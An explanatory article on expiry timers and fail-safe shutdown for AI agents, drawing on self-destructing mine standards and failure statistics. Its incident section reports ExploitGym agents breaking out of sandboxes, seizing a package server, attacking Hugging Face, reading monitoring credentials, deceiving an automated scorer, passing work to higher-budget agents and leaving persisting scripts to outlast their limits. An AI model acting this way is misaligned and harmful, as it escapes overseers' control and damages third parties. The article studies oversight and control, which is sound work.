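# Built-in expiry and fail-safe shutdown for AI agents that lose contact with their overseers

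## When an AI agent is out of its overseers' reach

Built-in expiry stops an AI agent at a set time or limit unless somebody acts to keep it going. It is a fail-safe design, which means that a failure brings the system to a safe condition. The dead man's handle on a train is a familiar example, because the brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go. Such designs now matter for AI because companies leave AI systems to work for hours or days without a person following each step. Built-in expiry can stop an agent even if nobody thinks to order it to stop or the order never arrives.

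An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over many steps, through software tools or machines. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent built on the same model can take a goal such as "find out why the website is slow and fix it", run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a review of agent products and research, concludes that the risks to people rise as users give up more control.

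*Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, defines AI agents by three properties, each a matter of degree. Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, says the first is the extent to which users state goals and leave the steps to the system. The second is the extent to which the system's output has effects outside the chat window, such as ordering a pizza or placing a trade. The third is how long the system keeps running after a person's last input, and this property makes expiry worth discussing.

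An overseer is the person or organisation with the right to watch, correct and stop an agent, such as the employee who gave it a task or the company that runs it. An overseer's work also includes dealing with problems the agent has caused. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists systems for reporting incidents and for "rollbacks", which void or undo an agent's actions.

Overseers can stop an agent with a kill switch, which works when someone sends a command, or with an expiry, which halts the agent automatically at a set time or limit unless someone acts to prevent it. If nobody does anything, an agent with only a kill switch keeps running. A kill switch fails when the overseer is absent or mistaken, while an expiry can halt useful work because the person who should have renewed it was ill that day.

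### Three ways to lose contact

An agent has lost contact when an overseer's command would not reach it, or when no overseer knows that it needs stopping. The second condition is easy to overlook, but it covers the best-documented case so far.

The most obvious way for overseers to lose contact with an agent is for the communication link to break. A drone that flies into radio jamming, for example, stops receiving its pilot's commands. Similarly, a network fault could cut off a software agent on a rented server from its operator's console but leave its connection to a customer's database intact. The agent could then keep working in the database but could not receive an order to stop.

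An overseer can also have a fully working connection to an agent and not know that anything is wrong. OpenAI was in that position for more than eleven days in July 2026.

The owner may also have died, left or forgotten the agent. Zittrain's example is somebody who pays for ten years of computing in advance, as one can for a domain name, and then abandons the agent. Someone could spend $500 on a bot that harasses a named person wherever that person appears online, and the bot would continue after its owner had forgotten the grudge. Services that need regular payment have a built-in checkpoint, because somebody has to keep paying and the payments can be traced to that person. Prepayment removes this checkpoint, and a self-sovereign agent, which earns the money to run itself, would never have needed a human sponsor. A kill switch may well exist in such a case, but "whoever got it started might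 be long gone", and strangers may struggle to find out where the agent is running.

Zittrain cites the Morris worm of 1988 as a precedent. This program spread between computers far more widely than its author, Robert Tappan Morris, intended. People removed it fairly easily once they understood it, because the internet was small and experts ran most of the machines, neither of which is true today.

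### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to exploit it. Staff launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

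Warnings began in May, when agents started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that all of them could reach, and an internal team noticed some of them getting onto the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board the agents had improvised in Artifactory, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives no reason for that advice. A week after the alert, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. After finding on July 5 that agents had taken administrator control of it, staff took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the holes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

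Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they used stolen credentials and software flaws to compromise parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked for six days on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also found that around 01:30 on July 12 a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. They suspect that some external process killed these agents, but they do not know which. OpenAI staff did not stop the agents to halt the attack, because nobody there knew of it.

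Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to action came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On July 20, staff blocked new launches and worked out the connection with Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that they learned of it when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it already had.

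Even then, the shutdown took more than a week. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models and locked down the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25, they stopped all training and use of the model at the centre of the incident. On July 29, they shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. It had been getting little traffic, and the earlier sweep had missed it.

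More than eleven days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the first command to stop them. The command would have worked at any point in that time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the test. This is partly right, but on June 27 the monitoring worked, and people looked at the result and let the run continue.

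The overlooked checkpoint is the best evidence that an expiry would have helped. A command to stop everything stops only what the sender knows is running, but a permission that lapsed every few days would have stopped the checkpoint even if nobody remembered it, provided that no automatic process kept renewing it. The case is weaker for the attack itself, because agents went from the open internet to Hugging Face's systems in a little over three days and a weekly expiry would have come too late. An expiry also depends on the judgement of whoever renews the permission. OpenAI, for example, approved the restart on July 7, after two days of examining a compromise that the agents had caused.

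OpenAI could still have shut the models down at any point, because they ran on its own computers. Agents placed scripts and files on other companies' machines, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any copying of the weights to an outside computer. OpenAI never states outright that the weights stayed on its computers, though, and *…but have the weights left the server?*, a commentary from before the August report, demanded that the company prove it. The demand is reasonable, because locking down the originals would not have stopped a copy running elsewhere.

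These agents worked to deceive the automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts, but they did not try hard to hide from people. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written after the investigation, thinks they could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had tried. At the end of August, Cotra expected that within six months leading agents would probably be able to maintain a covert deployment inside an AI company. This is a personal forecast, but it describes a loss of contact in which the overseer can still shut the agents down but never learns of a reason to do so.

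Other developers have had similar surprises. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The incident became an example in the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models.

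As one of its remedies, OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. This goes beyond a kill switch because the run would stop without anyone acting. It is a small-scale form of expiry, though an alarm still has to go off first.

### Zittrain's proposal

The idea of making expiry a standard feature of AI agents goes back to Zittrain's 2024 essay in The Atlantic, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*. He proposed that agents come with standard limits, suited to their original purpose, on how many actions they take, how long they run or how much impact they have.

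Zittrain wants AI agents to halt after a certain number of steps and stay halted until a human revives them. He bases this on a rule from the early internet. Data crosses the network in packets, which pass from router to router until they arrive. If someone has misconfigured the routers, a packet can circulate for ever, and enough such packets would clog the network. Each packet therefore carries a number, its "time to live". Every router lowers the number by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. Nobody has to notice the lost packet, find its sender or send a command.

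The limit would also serve as a label. Some agents need more steps than others, but people would likely ask why an agent was marked for a million. Zittrain pairs this with a kind of licence plate for agents, which would let the authorities trace an agent to the person behind it without making that person's identity public. To encourage labelling, the law could cap the liability of those who label their agents. He would set these standards before agents become widespread, since finding and retrofitting those already in use would be much harder.

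The analogy is weak in two ways. Hops between routers are much alike, but an agent's step may be reading a file or emptying a bank account, so counting steps limits how long an agent acts but is a poor guide to the damage it can do. This is presumably why the proposal also mentions impact, but there is no ready-made way to count it. The second weakness is that routers enforce a packet's limit and all follow the same rule, while agents run on many companies' machines, with no common rule for counting their steps.

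### The mine as a precedent

Landmines are a much older example of a device that acts when nobody can reach it. Soldiers lay a mine and move on, and it stays live after the front has shifted, the war has ended and the maps have been lost. All three kinds of lost contact can hold at once: the mine cannot receive orders, the people walking over it do not know it is there, and the army that laid it may no longer exist. One engineering answer was a timer that destroys the mine after a set period. Because lives depend on that timer, it has written reliability standards, field measurements of how often it fails, and decades of legal argument over whether it is good enough, while AI agents have no comparable record.

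But a mine cannot plan, move, copy itself or try to avoid its own destruction. Some mines carry a device that sets them off when a deminer tries to move them, but it is a fixed trap that cannot look for a way around the timer. An agent can leave work for others to continue, even if its own timer works. The agents in OpenAI's test already had a kind of limit, a budget that ended their run when they had used it up. Wijk and colleagues found that on July 9 the agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents near the end of their budgets set up scripts to send information back to the board after the agents had stopped.

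## What the standard for self-destructing mines requires

An early legal rule for weapons beyond their owners' reach covers sea mines. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, navies laid thousands of mines around the ports of eastern Russia, which harmed merchant shipping during and after the war. According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts, the leading naval powers then wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones, while rising powers wanted to keep them for blockades and for slowing pursuers. They compromised on Hague Convention VIII of 1907.

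The Convention covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after those who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo once it had missed its target. The one-hour limit gave a fleeing warship time to escape but spared most merchant ships that might come by later. According to the Evening Post's *Submarine Mines* (1907), a New Zealand newspaper report on the negotiations, Italy proposed this limit, while Japan preferred an unspecified "limited period".

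These rules had large gaps. An anchored mine that stayed on its mooring could remain live, because states promised only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time. States that lacked suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The Convention also sets no limit on how many mines' mechanisms may fail. Despite these gaps, Chatham House described the Convention in 2014 as customary law, binding on all states, and as still the only treaty on naval mines.

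### From a choice of mechanisms to a fixed requirement

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980) covered "remotely delivered" land mines, which aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. An army could use them only in areas with military objectives, and only if it either could record their location accurately or had fitted each mine with a neutralising mechanism. The mechanism could work automatically, like an AI agent's built-in expiry, or by remote control, like a kill switch. The protocol set no deadline for neutralising the mines and no permitted failure rate.

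Governments tightened this in Geneva with *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), or Amended Protocol II. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons liable to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. The protocol has been in force since 3 December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty record *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. Each scattered anti-personnel mine, the kind a person sets off, must now stop working by itself, whereas a map or a remote control used to be enough.

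Amended Protocol II distinguishes three ways for this to happen:

- Self-destruction means that an automatic mechanism, inside the mine or attached to it, destroys the mine.
- Self-neutralisation means that a built-in automatic mechanism makes the mine inoperable.
- Self-deactivation means that the mine becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

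Anti-personnel mines covered by the standard must self-destruct, with self-deactivation as a backup. Arming the mine starts a timer, and when the timer runs out the mine blows itself up. The fuze, which sets off the explosive, also needs a battery, so if the timer fails, the mine stays dangerous only until the battery goes flat. According to the U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998), American mines had timer settings of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, all well below the legal maximum.

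A broken timer leaves a live mine on the ground, whereas a poor battery makes the mine stop working early. Only the battery is therefore strictly fail-safe. It resembles the dead man's handle on a train, because the mine needs a continuing supply of power to stay dangerous. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations considered early battery failure especially valuable in cheap mines from countries with little technology, since bad workmanship would shorten the danger. The concern with batteries is that one might last longer than its designers intended.

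A mine's anti-handling device, a trap that goes off when a deminer moves the mine, could have its own power source and keep working after the mine's battery dies. Amended Protocol II therefore bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can outlast the mine's main function. AI agents raise the same problem when they leave behind scripts that keep running, as some did in OpenAI's test.

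The modern periods also differ from the 1907 Hague hour in that they run from the day the army places the mine, not from the moment whoever laid it loses control of it. A mine with a modern timer therefore does not need to detect a loss of contact, but the timer also destroys mines that the army still controls and might want to keep.

### Which mines the standard covers

The full requirement applies to every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine, and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside a marked and guarded area. Soldiers must monitor such an area, and a fence or other barrier must keep civilians out. Before abandoning the area, the army must either clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept responsibility for protecting and clearing it. Mines that throw fragments in one direction need no fence for the first 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close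 by and keeps civilians away.

An army can therefore either keep people at the minefield or rely on a mechanism that works without them. This principle is reasonable and would carry over to an AI agent that somebody watches continuously. But if an enemy attack forces the army out of the area, it no longer has to guard or clear the mines until it regains control. The force that takes over only has to protect civilians as far as is feasible. Long-lived mines can then be left with neither a guard nor a timer when their owner has lost contact with them.

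The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had warned of this in a January 1996 statement, *Review Conference of the States Parties to the 1980 Convention*. It objected that the draft allowed ordinary mines in unfenced areas during enemy action, when restrictions were most needed. The final text kept a similar exception. The ICRC also expected that armies would often lay ordinary mines outside fenced areas regardless of the rules, because factories could still make and sell them.

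The rule for anti-vehicle mines is much weaker. Remotely delivered ones need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup, but only "to the extent feasible". The rule sets no percentage and no number of days. The backup has to stop the mine when the mine no longer serves its military purpose, and an army could argue that a minefield on a disputed border serves its purpose for decades. Anti-vehicle mines that soldiers lay by hand need no such mechanism.

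The United States wanted a firmer rule for anti-vehicle mines but could not get agreement. New Zealand's delegate complained about the result at the closing session, according to the United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996). A 2016 meeting report by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) found that states had still taken no specific international action on these mines. This gap matters more because Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The ICRC had warned that the word "primarily" might let a mine with two purposes escape the stricter rules.

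States with old stocks could also postpone compliance until as late as December 2007, nine years after Amended Protocol II came into force. This applied only to mines made before the protocol came into force, and the deadline was the same for every state, however late it joined. In the meantime, hand-laid mines outside guarded areas still had to deactivate themselves within 120 days, so states could postpone only the self-destruction requirement for them. Remotely delivered mines had to either self-destruct or deactivate themselves. The standard had some effect even before it became binding. Pakistan's delegate told the closing session that the government had frozen production of a type of remotely delivered mine that it did not expect to meet the requirements.

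### What the numbers imply

The Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. With the backup included, it allows no more than 1 in 1,000 to still function as mines after 120 days.

There is no separate figure for the backup, but it follows from the other two. Leaving aside timers that go off late, a mine still works on day 120 only if its timer has failed and its backup has failed as well:

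P(still works) = P(timer fails) × P(backup fails, given that the timer failed)

0.001 = 0.10 × 0.01

If the timers only just meet the requirement, the standard allows the backup to fail in at most 1 in 100 of the mines whose timers have failed. If the two layers fail independently, the backup's failure rate is the same across all mines, so a manufacturer can measure it by testing backups alone. The calculation is wrong if one fault, such as a bad production batch, can disable both layers.

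The more reliable the timer is, the less reliable the backup has to be. If timers fail in 1 case in 100, the backup may fail in 1 case in 10. A timer that failed only once in 1,000 times would meet the overall limit of 1 failure in 1,000 by itself, but Amended Protocol II would still require a backup in every mine. This is sensible because a failure rate that low is hard to establish, and a manufacturer may be wrong about it.

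Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them arm correctly. The standard sets no limit for the first 29 days, so all 10,000 could be live on day 29. The ICRC raises this problem in a more recent statement, objecting that even self-deactivating mines can kill while they are active. On day 30, at most 1,000 may be left. The next limit applies on day 120, when at most 10 may still work, so all 1,000 could be live for most of the 90 days in between.

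Unless their timers went off late, the other 990 remain on the ground as duds, which still contain explosive but have no power to set it off. A farmer who finds a mine cannot tell by looking whether it is a dud or one of the 10 live ones. The ICRC pointed out that fear of live mines is enough to keep people off large areas of land. The risk of injury may depend only on the 10 live mines, but closer to 1,000 mines can deter people from ploughing the field.

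The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations was more optimistic. It noted that the United Nations also uses a 99.9% standard to declare a minefield cleared, and added that compliant mines would do even better in practice because every battery eventually runs out. If so, the 10 mines left on day 120 would also go dead in time, whereas an ordinary mine typically stays active for about 30 years. The battery argument is fair for mines that depend on their batteries. But the comparison with clearance is a little generous, because a declaration of clearance concerns a particular piece of land, while the mine standard predicts how a design will perform.

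A limit on the percentage of mines that fail also doesn't cap the total number left live. An army that lays a million compliant mines may leave 1,000 live ones after 120 days. The ICRC thought this a major danger, because armies that believed the mines were safe would lay them in large quantities without maps or fences. Amended Protocol II requires records, including the self-destruction periods of scattered mines, but it does not limit how many mines an army may lay. Similarly, a company that halved the rate at which its AI agents outlived their expiry, but ran ten times as many agents, would have five times as many stray ones.

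### A standard without a test

The standard sets a time limit and a maximum failure rate and requires a backup, but it provides no way to prove that a mine meets these requirements. The thresholds govern how states "design and construct" their mines. The Technical Annex contains no test procedure or sample size, and it doesn't specify the heat, cold or damp in which the mechanism must work. No independent body tests the mines or inspects the factories.

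The standard leaves compliance to governments, which must prevent and punish violations, train their soldiers, and consult one another if problems arise. They also file annual reports, which can cover the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements. New mines must be marked, as durably as possible, with the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. An investigator could use these markings to trace a bad batch, but nobody is required to investigate.

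The negotiators knew about the omission. In January 1996 the ICRC complained that the conference had not discussed how anyone would demonstrate reliability, and asked whether it would be by "experience alone". When the conference ended in May, UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali called it disappointing that states had not agreed on independent verification. President Clinton told the Senate in the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997) that the provisions on verification and compliance were less rigorous than the United States had proposed.

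To be 95% confident that its mines meet the standard, a state would have to lay about 3,000 of them, wait 120 days and find none that still worked. If even one did, it would need a larger sample. When exactly 1 mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, the chance that a sample of *n* mines contains no working one is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 mines. A developer who wanted to show that no more than 1 in 1,000 AI agents outlive their expiry would need as many trials, though software trials are much cheaper to run.

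Testing the layers separately takes far fewer mines. At the same level of confidence, testing about 30 timers without a failure would support the 10% figure, and testing about 300 backups with the same result would support the 1% figure. But multiplying the two figures is valid only if the layers fail independently, and separate tests cannot show that they do.

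## How often self-destruct mechanisms fail in testing and in war

The best field measurements of a self-destruct mechanism come from the M85, an Israeli bomblet. Bomblets are the small explosives inside a cluster munition, which is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters them over a wide area. An M85 weighs about 300 grams and is designed to explode when it hits the ground. Older American bomblets often failed to explode on impact, so Israel Military Industries built a self-destruct device into the M85.

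In *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern compared the M85 bomblet's test results with what searchers found in Lebanon after the 2006 war. King, a former British bomb disposal officer, runs C King Associates. Dullum worked for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Østern for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and opposes cluster munitions.

As an M85 bomblet falls, its spin and the drag on a ribbon move a slide into position, which arms the fuze and lights a slow-burning delay. When the bomblet lands, a striker should hit the detonator. If this fails, the delay should set off the detonator 15 seconds after being lit, usually 5 to 7 seconds after landing.

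A mine is meant to lie on the ground unexploded, so its self-destruct timer is the main way of getting rid of it, and every timer failure leaves a mine behind. The M85 bomblet's self-destruct device only backs up an impact fuze. The bomblet's overall failure rate depends on both parts, so it is a poor guide to how often a mine's timer would fail. In Norwegian tests, the M85's device failed about 1 time in 4 when it was needed. That rate is a closer comparison, but still a loose one, because American mines have electronic timers instead of the M85's burning delay.

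### What the tests found

Manufacturers and many of the states that stocked the M85 bomblet put its failure rate below 1%. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%, which matches the results of acceptance tests on new ammunition. When the British Army tested its stock in Norway in 2005, 2.3% of the bomblets failed. The Ministry of Defence then combined the two sets of results and reported 1.9%.

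In 2004 Norway told other governments that it had set a national limit of 1% for duds and believed its own cluster munitions met it. After the press reported the British result and a Norwegian one of 2.04%, the defence minister ordered a larger trial. In 2006 the army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85 bomblets, of which 104, or 1.11%, failed to explode. The rate was 0.92% with the weaker of two propellant charges and 1.47% with the stronger one, which is used for longer ranges, so the M85 met Norway's limit only with the weaker charge.

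### Counting duds in Lebanon

Israel did not release the number of M85s it fired or their targets, so King and colleagues estimated the number of shells at each site from the debris. A shell leaves an empty casing, a base section, the plate that pushed the bomblets out, and often a crater. Each shell of the type they found had carried 49 bomblets. Searchers counted the duds on the surface and used detectors to look for buried ones to a depth of 20 centimetres.

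They knew of 107 places with either M85s or a near-identical bomblet that had no self-destruct device. They confirmed 19 of these as M85 sites and studied six in detail, of which three had enough evidence for a failure rate:

- At one site near the village of Aytarun, at least 19 duds came from no more than four shells, a rate of at least 9.6%. There were probably only three shells, which would make it nearly 13%.
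- At a second site near Aytarun, 17 duds came from three shells, or 11.5%.
- At Bafliyah, 6 duds came from a single shell, or 12.2%.

In total, 42 of the 392 bomblets were duds, or 10.7%. At another site, the researchers knew of at least 20 duds in a square of 50 by 50 metres. They calculated that at a failure rate of 1%, about 40 shells would have had to hit the same spot, which would have left obvious traces.

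These rates leave out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low, since the bomblets did not cause those failures. Three such shells at Bafliyah left 43 duds, and including them would raise the rate there to 25%. Leaving them out is a fair way to judge the bomblet, but it understates the danger to residents.

The main weakness is the small, non-random sample of eight shells. People reported a site only if they found duds, so shells that worked perfectly never entered the study. But this bias is too small to explain the result. If the true dud rate were 1% and bomblets failed independently, about 39% of shells would leave at least one dud, and those shells would average 1.3 duds each. The measured rate among those shells would be about 2.6%, far below 10%.

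Failure rates probably varied from place to place. The Mines Advisory Group, another clearance organisation, estimated 1.5–3% at a different M85 site, although it expected a fuller search to find more duds. In Iraq, a Norwegian disposal expert remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4–8%, but nobody there kept systematic records. The 10% figure is strong evidence against the 1% claim, but it may not be the average for the whole war, which King and colleagues did not set out to measure.

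### Why the tests looked better than combat

Norway's test range is flat and covered in hard gravel, which suits an impact fuze. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets armed properly and then failed to explode on landing. The self-destruct device destroyed 26 of these and failed on the other 9. Because the trial tested the device only 35 times, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 43%. Without the device, the overall failure rate would have risen only from 1.11% to 1.38%.

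The other 95 duds had never armed, and the self-destruct device cannot work until the bomblet arms. Arming can fail if, for example, bomblets knock against each other as they leave the shell and jam the slide. The device also shares its detonator with the impact fuze, so a faulty detonator disables both. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had armed fully, so both their impact fuzes and their self-destruct devices had failed.

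Stronger propellant charges make a shell spin faster, which puts more stress on the bomblets. In the Norwegian trial, failures increased above about 160 revolutions per second. Israel has guns that can fire a stronger charge than Norway's could, but King and colleagues did not know which charge it used in Lebanon. Combat also adds tired soldiers, rough handling and bad weather. The Norwegian army stopped its trial for a day because wind noise interfered with the microphones that recorded the explosions.

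The trial revealed little about the self-destruct device because the gravel was hard. Hard ground is a weaker explanation for the gap between 1% and 10%, because most of the ground in Lebanon was hard too. King and colleagues call the conditions there favourable, with professional gun crews, well-kept ammunition and little return fire. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, but the researchers doubted that this mattered much. Faster spin is a plausible cause, but the study does not establish how much of the gap it explains.

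### What counts as a failure

Some manufacturers and governments count only armed duds, which they call "dangerous" or "hazardous". In an example that Norwegian People's Aid uses in its training slides, a test of 5,000 bomblets leaves 350 duds, of which 35 are armed:

Failure rate = 350 / 5,000 = 7%

"Dangerous dud" rate = 35 / 5,000 = 0.7%

The same test results would fail a 1% limit on all duds but pass a 1% limit on "dangerous" ones. In 2007, Germany proposed a limit on dangerous duds only. Israel Military Industries told an Australian Senate inquiry that the M85 had a hazardous dud rate of 0.06%, and compared this with rates of 20–40% for American bomblets. The American figures apparently covered all duds, so the comparison greatly overstated the M85's advantage. If half of the M85 duds in Lebanon were armed, the hazardous dud rate there was around 5%.

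Unarmed duds can also explode, so a failure rate that counts only armed duds leaves out some of the danger. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment expected to show that unarmed duds were harmless, and put 133 of them, of two types, into cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. Of these, 32 exploded, including 18 of the 93 M85s. Dropping M85 duds 12 metres onto a steel floor set off only 2.4% of them. Unarmed duds may well be safer than armed ones.

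### Mines in the 1991 Gulf War

Most of the available figures on mines come from the United States. The fullest collection is *Military Operations* (2002), a review of land mines in the 1991 Gulf War by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the U.S. government for Congress. American aircraft and artillery scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during that war.

The Department of Defense claimed that only 1 mine in 10,000 fails to self-destruct. It based this on tests of nearly 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, which left no live mines. At that rate, the Gulf War should have produced about 12 duds. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977. Some of the military's own figures are also far higher than 1 in 10,000:

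| Who produced the figure | What they counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Mines that failed to self-destruct at a proving ground | 0.01% |
| Army field manual (1998) | Scattered mines that fail to self-destruct as intended | 2–5% |
| Army study (2000) | Duds among RAAM anti-tank mines, which artillery fires | Over 7% with short timers, over 10% with long ones |
| Department of Defense test records | Mines of the Volcano system that failed a test in any way | 66 of 564, or 12% |
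| Conventional Munitions Systems | Duds in one sector of Kuwait, as a share of all mines used in the war | 1,977 of about 118,000, or 1.7% |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The Volcano failures include 24 mines that never armed and 6 that exploded early, but only 1 dud that could still explode. A tester could therefore report either a 12% failure rate or a 0.2% hazardous dud rate for the same mines.

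The Department of Defense dismissed the contractor's data as unreliable. It pointed out that the contractor reported 746 RAAM duds, although American forces had fired only 432 RAAM mines during the war. Either the contractor misidentified some of the duds or the military's records are incomplete. The records did have gaps. According to an Army report, the Air Force flew over 35 missions with Gator mines, another scattered type, without recording them.

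This objection is fair, but the contractor's count still contradicts the claim of 1 in 10,000. Excluding every RAAM leaves 1,231 duds, about 100 times as many as the department's rate predicts. A department project manager who visited the clearance operation in 1992 judged its recording thorough and accurate. GAO also notes that the department offered no alternative count.

A mine that failed to self-destruct may still have become harmless when its battery ran out. The department claims that this backup is more than 99.999% reliable. The contractor's count cannot be used to test that claim because it does not distinguish live mines from dead ones. The clearance teams treated all the mines as dangerous. Some team members believed that Gator mines had exploded without a trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

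By the contractor's count, American mines failed much more often than the department claimed, but they may still have met the later standard in Amended Protocol II, which allows 10% of timers to fail. GAO had no counts from the other six sectors or from Iraq, so the true failure rate could be considerably higher than 1.7%.

Some mines fail before they need their self-destruct timers. In 58 tests of the Gator system, seven dispensers failed. About 1% of the mines released broke on landing, and 5% of the surviving anti-personnel mines did not arm. Combined, these rates suggest that about one anti-personnel mine in six never became active. The treaty's limit covers only activated mines, so these would not count against it, but someone still has to clear them. American mines also test their own circuits when they arm. About 0.5% fail this check and destroy themselves immediately, a fail-safe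 that keeps a mine with a detectable fault from relying on its timer.

The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) was more favourable. Its expert committee concluded that self-destructing and self-deactivating anti-personnel mines pose no significant humanitarian hazard if armies use them lawfully. The chapter with this conclusion explains the design but gives no measured failure rate. It puts the normal battery life at about 60 days, whereas the Defense Department's mine office told GAO it was 90 to 120 days. The committee's view is an informed opinion and cannot settle the dispute about what happened in Kuwait.

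Human Rights Watch cites court documents with a much higher figure for one American system, the Modular Pack Mine System: 40% of its anti-personnel mines were hazardous duds. Production ended in 1993 amid lawsuits and allegations of fraud by a contractor. Because these mines were badly made, their failure rate is weak evidence about other mines with a similar design, but it shows that poor manufacturing can make a soundly designed mine fail.

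No comparable public count appears to exist for Soviet or Russian mines. According to the National Research Council, the Soviet Union copied an American mine as the PFM-1 and the self-destructing PFM-1S, and used them in large quantities in Afghanistan. Clearance teams could count the duds they find there, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many self-destructing mines the army scattered.

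### Totals and sample sizes

A low failure rate can still leave many duds. Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon in 2006, according to Israeli media reports. If only 1% had failed, about 40,000 duds would have remained. Norwegian People's Aid repeated this point in September 2025, when it re-released the M85 study because some European states were considering leaving the treaty that bans cluster munitions. It also compared two versions of the same American missile, assuming a 10% failure rate for the explosives in both. Five hundred missiles with a single warhead each would leave 50 duds, while 500 with 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500.

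Low rates are also hard to prove. About 3,000 trials support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence only if no device fails. If some do, the manufacturer needs enough trials to show that a worse device would rarely have done so well. For a limit *p* and *s* observed failures, the required number of trials is the smallest *n* for which

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) < 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *s*

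Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. The sum is the chance that a device that only just reaches the limit would produce *s* failures or fewer. King and colleagues calculated the following sample sizes:

| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
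| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

A test of 1,000 devices can therefore never establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even if all of them work.

The American claim for timers passes this check. A rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the Department of Defense had more than twice as many. The claim for batteries does not pass, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 would need about 300,000. But the evidence from Kuwait contradicts the timer claim. A larger sample reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't correct for the proving ground being easier on the mines than a battlefield.

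### Testing an AI agent's expiry

A developer can easily run many trials of an AI agent's expiry, but making them resemble real use is harder. If the agent will run for three days on a customer's servers with an unreliable connection, the developer should test it for three days on similar servers and interrupt the connection. The developer should also vary the settings between trials, because even 3,000 trials with the same settings won't reveal a fault that occurs only under different ones.

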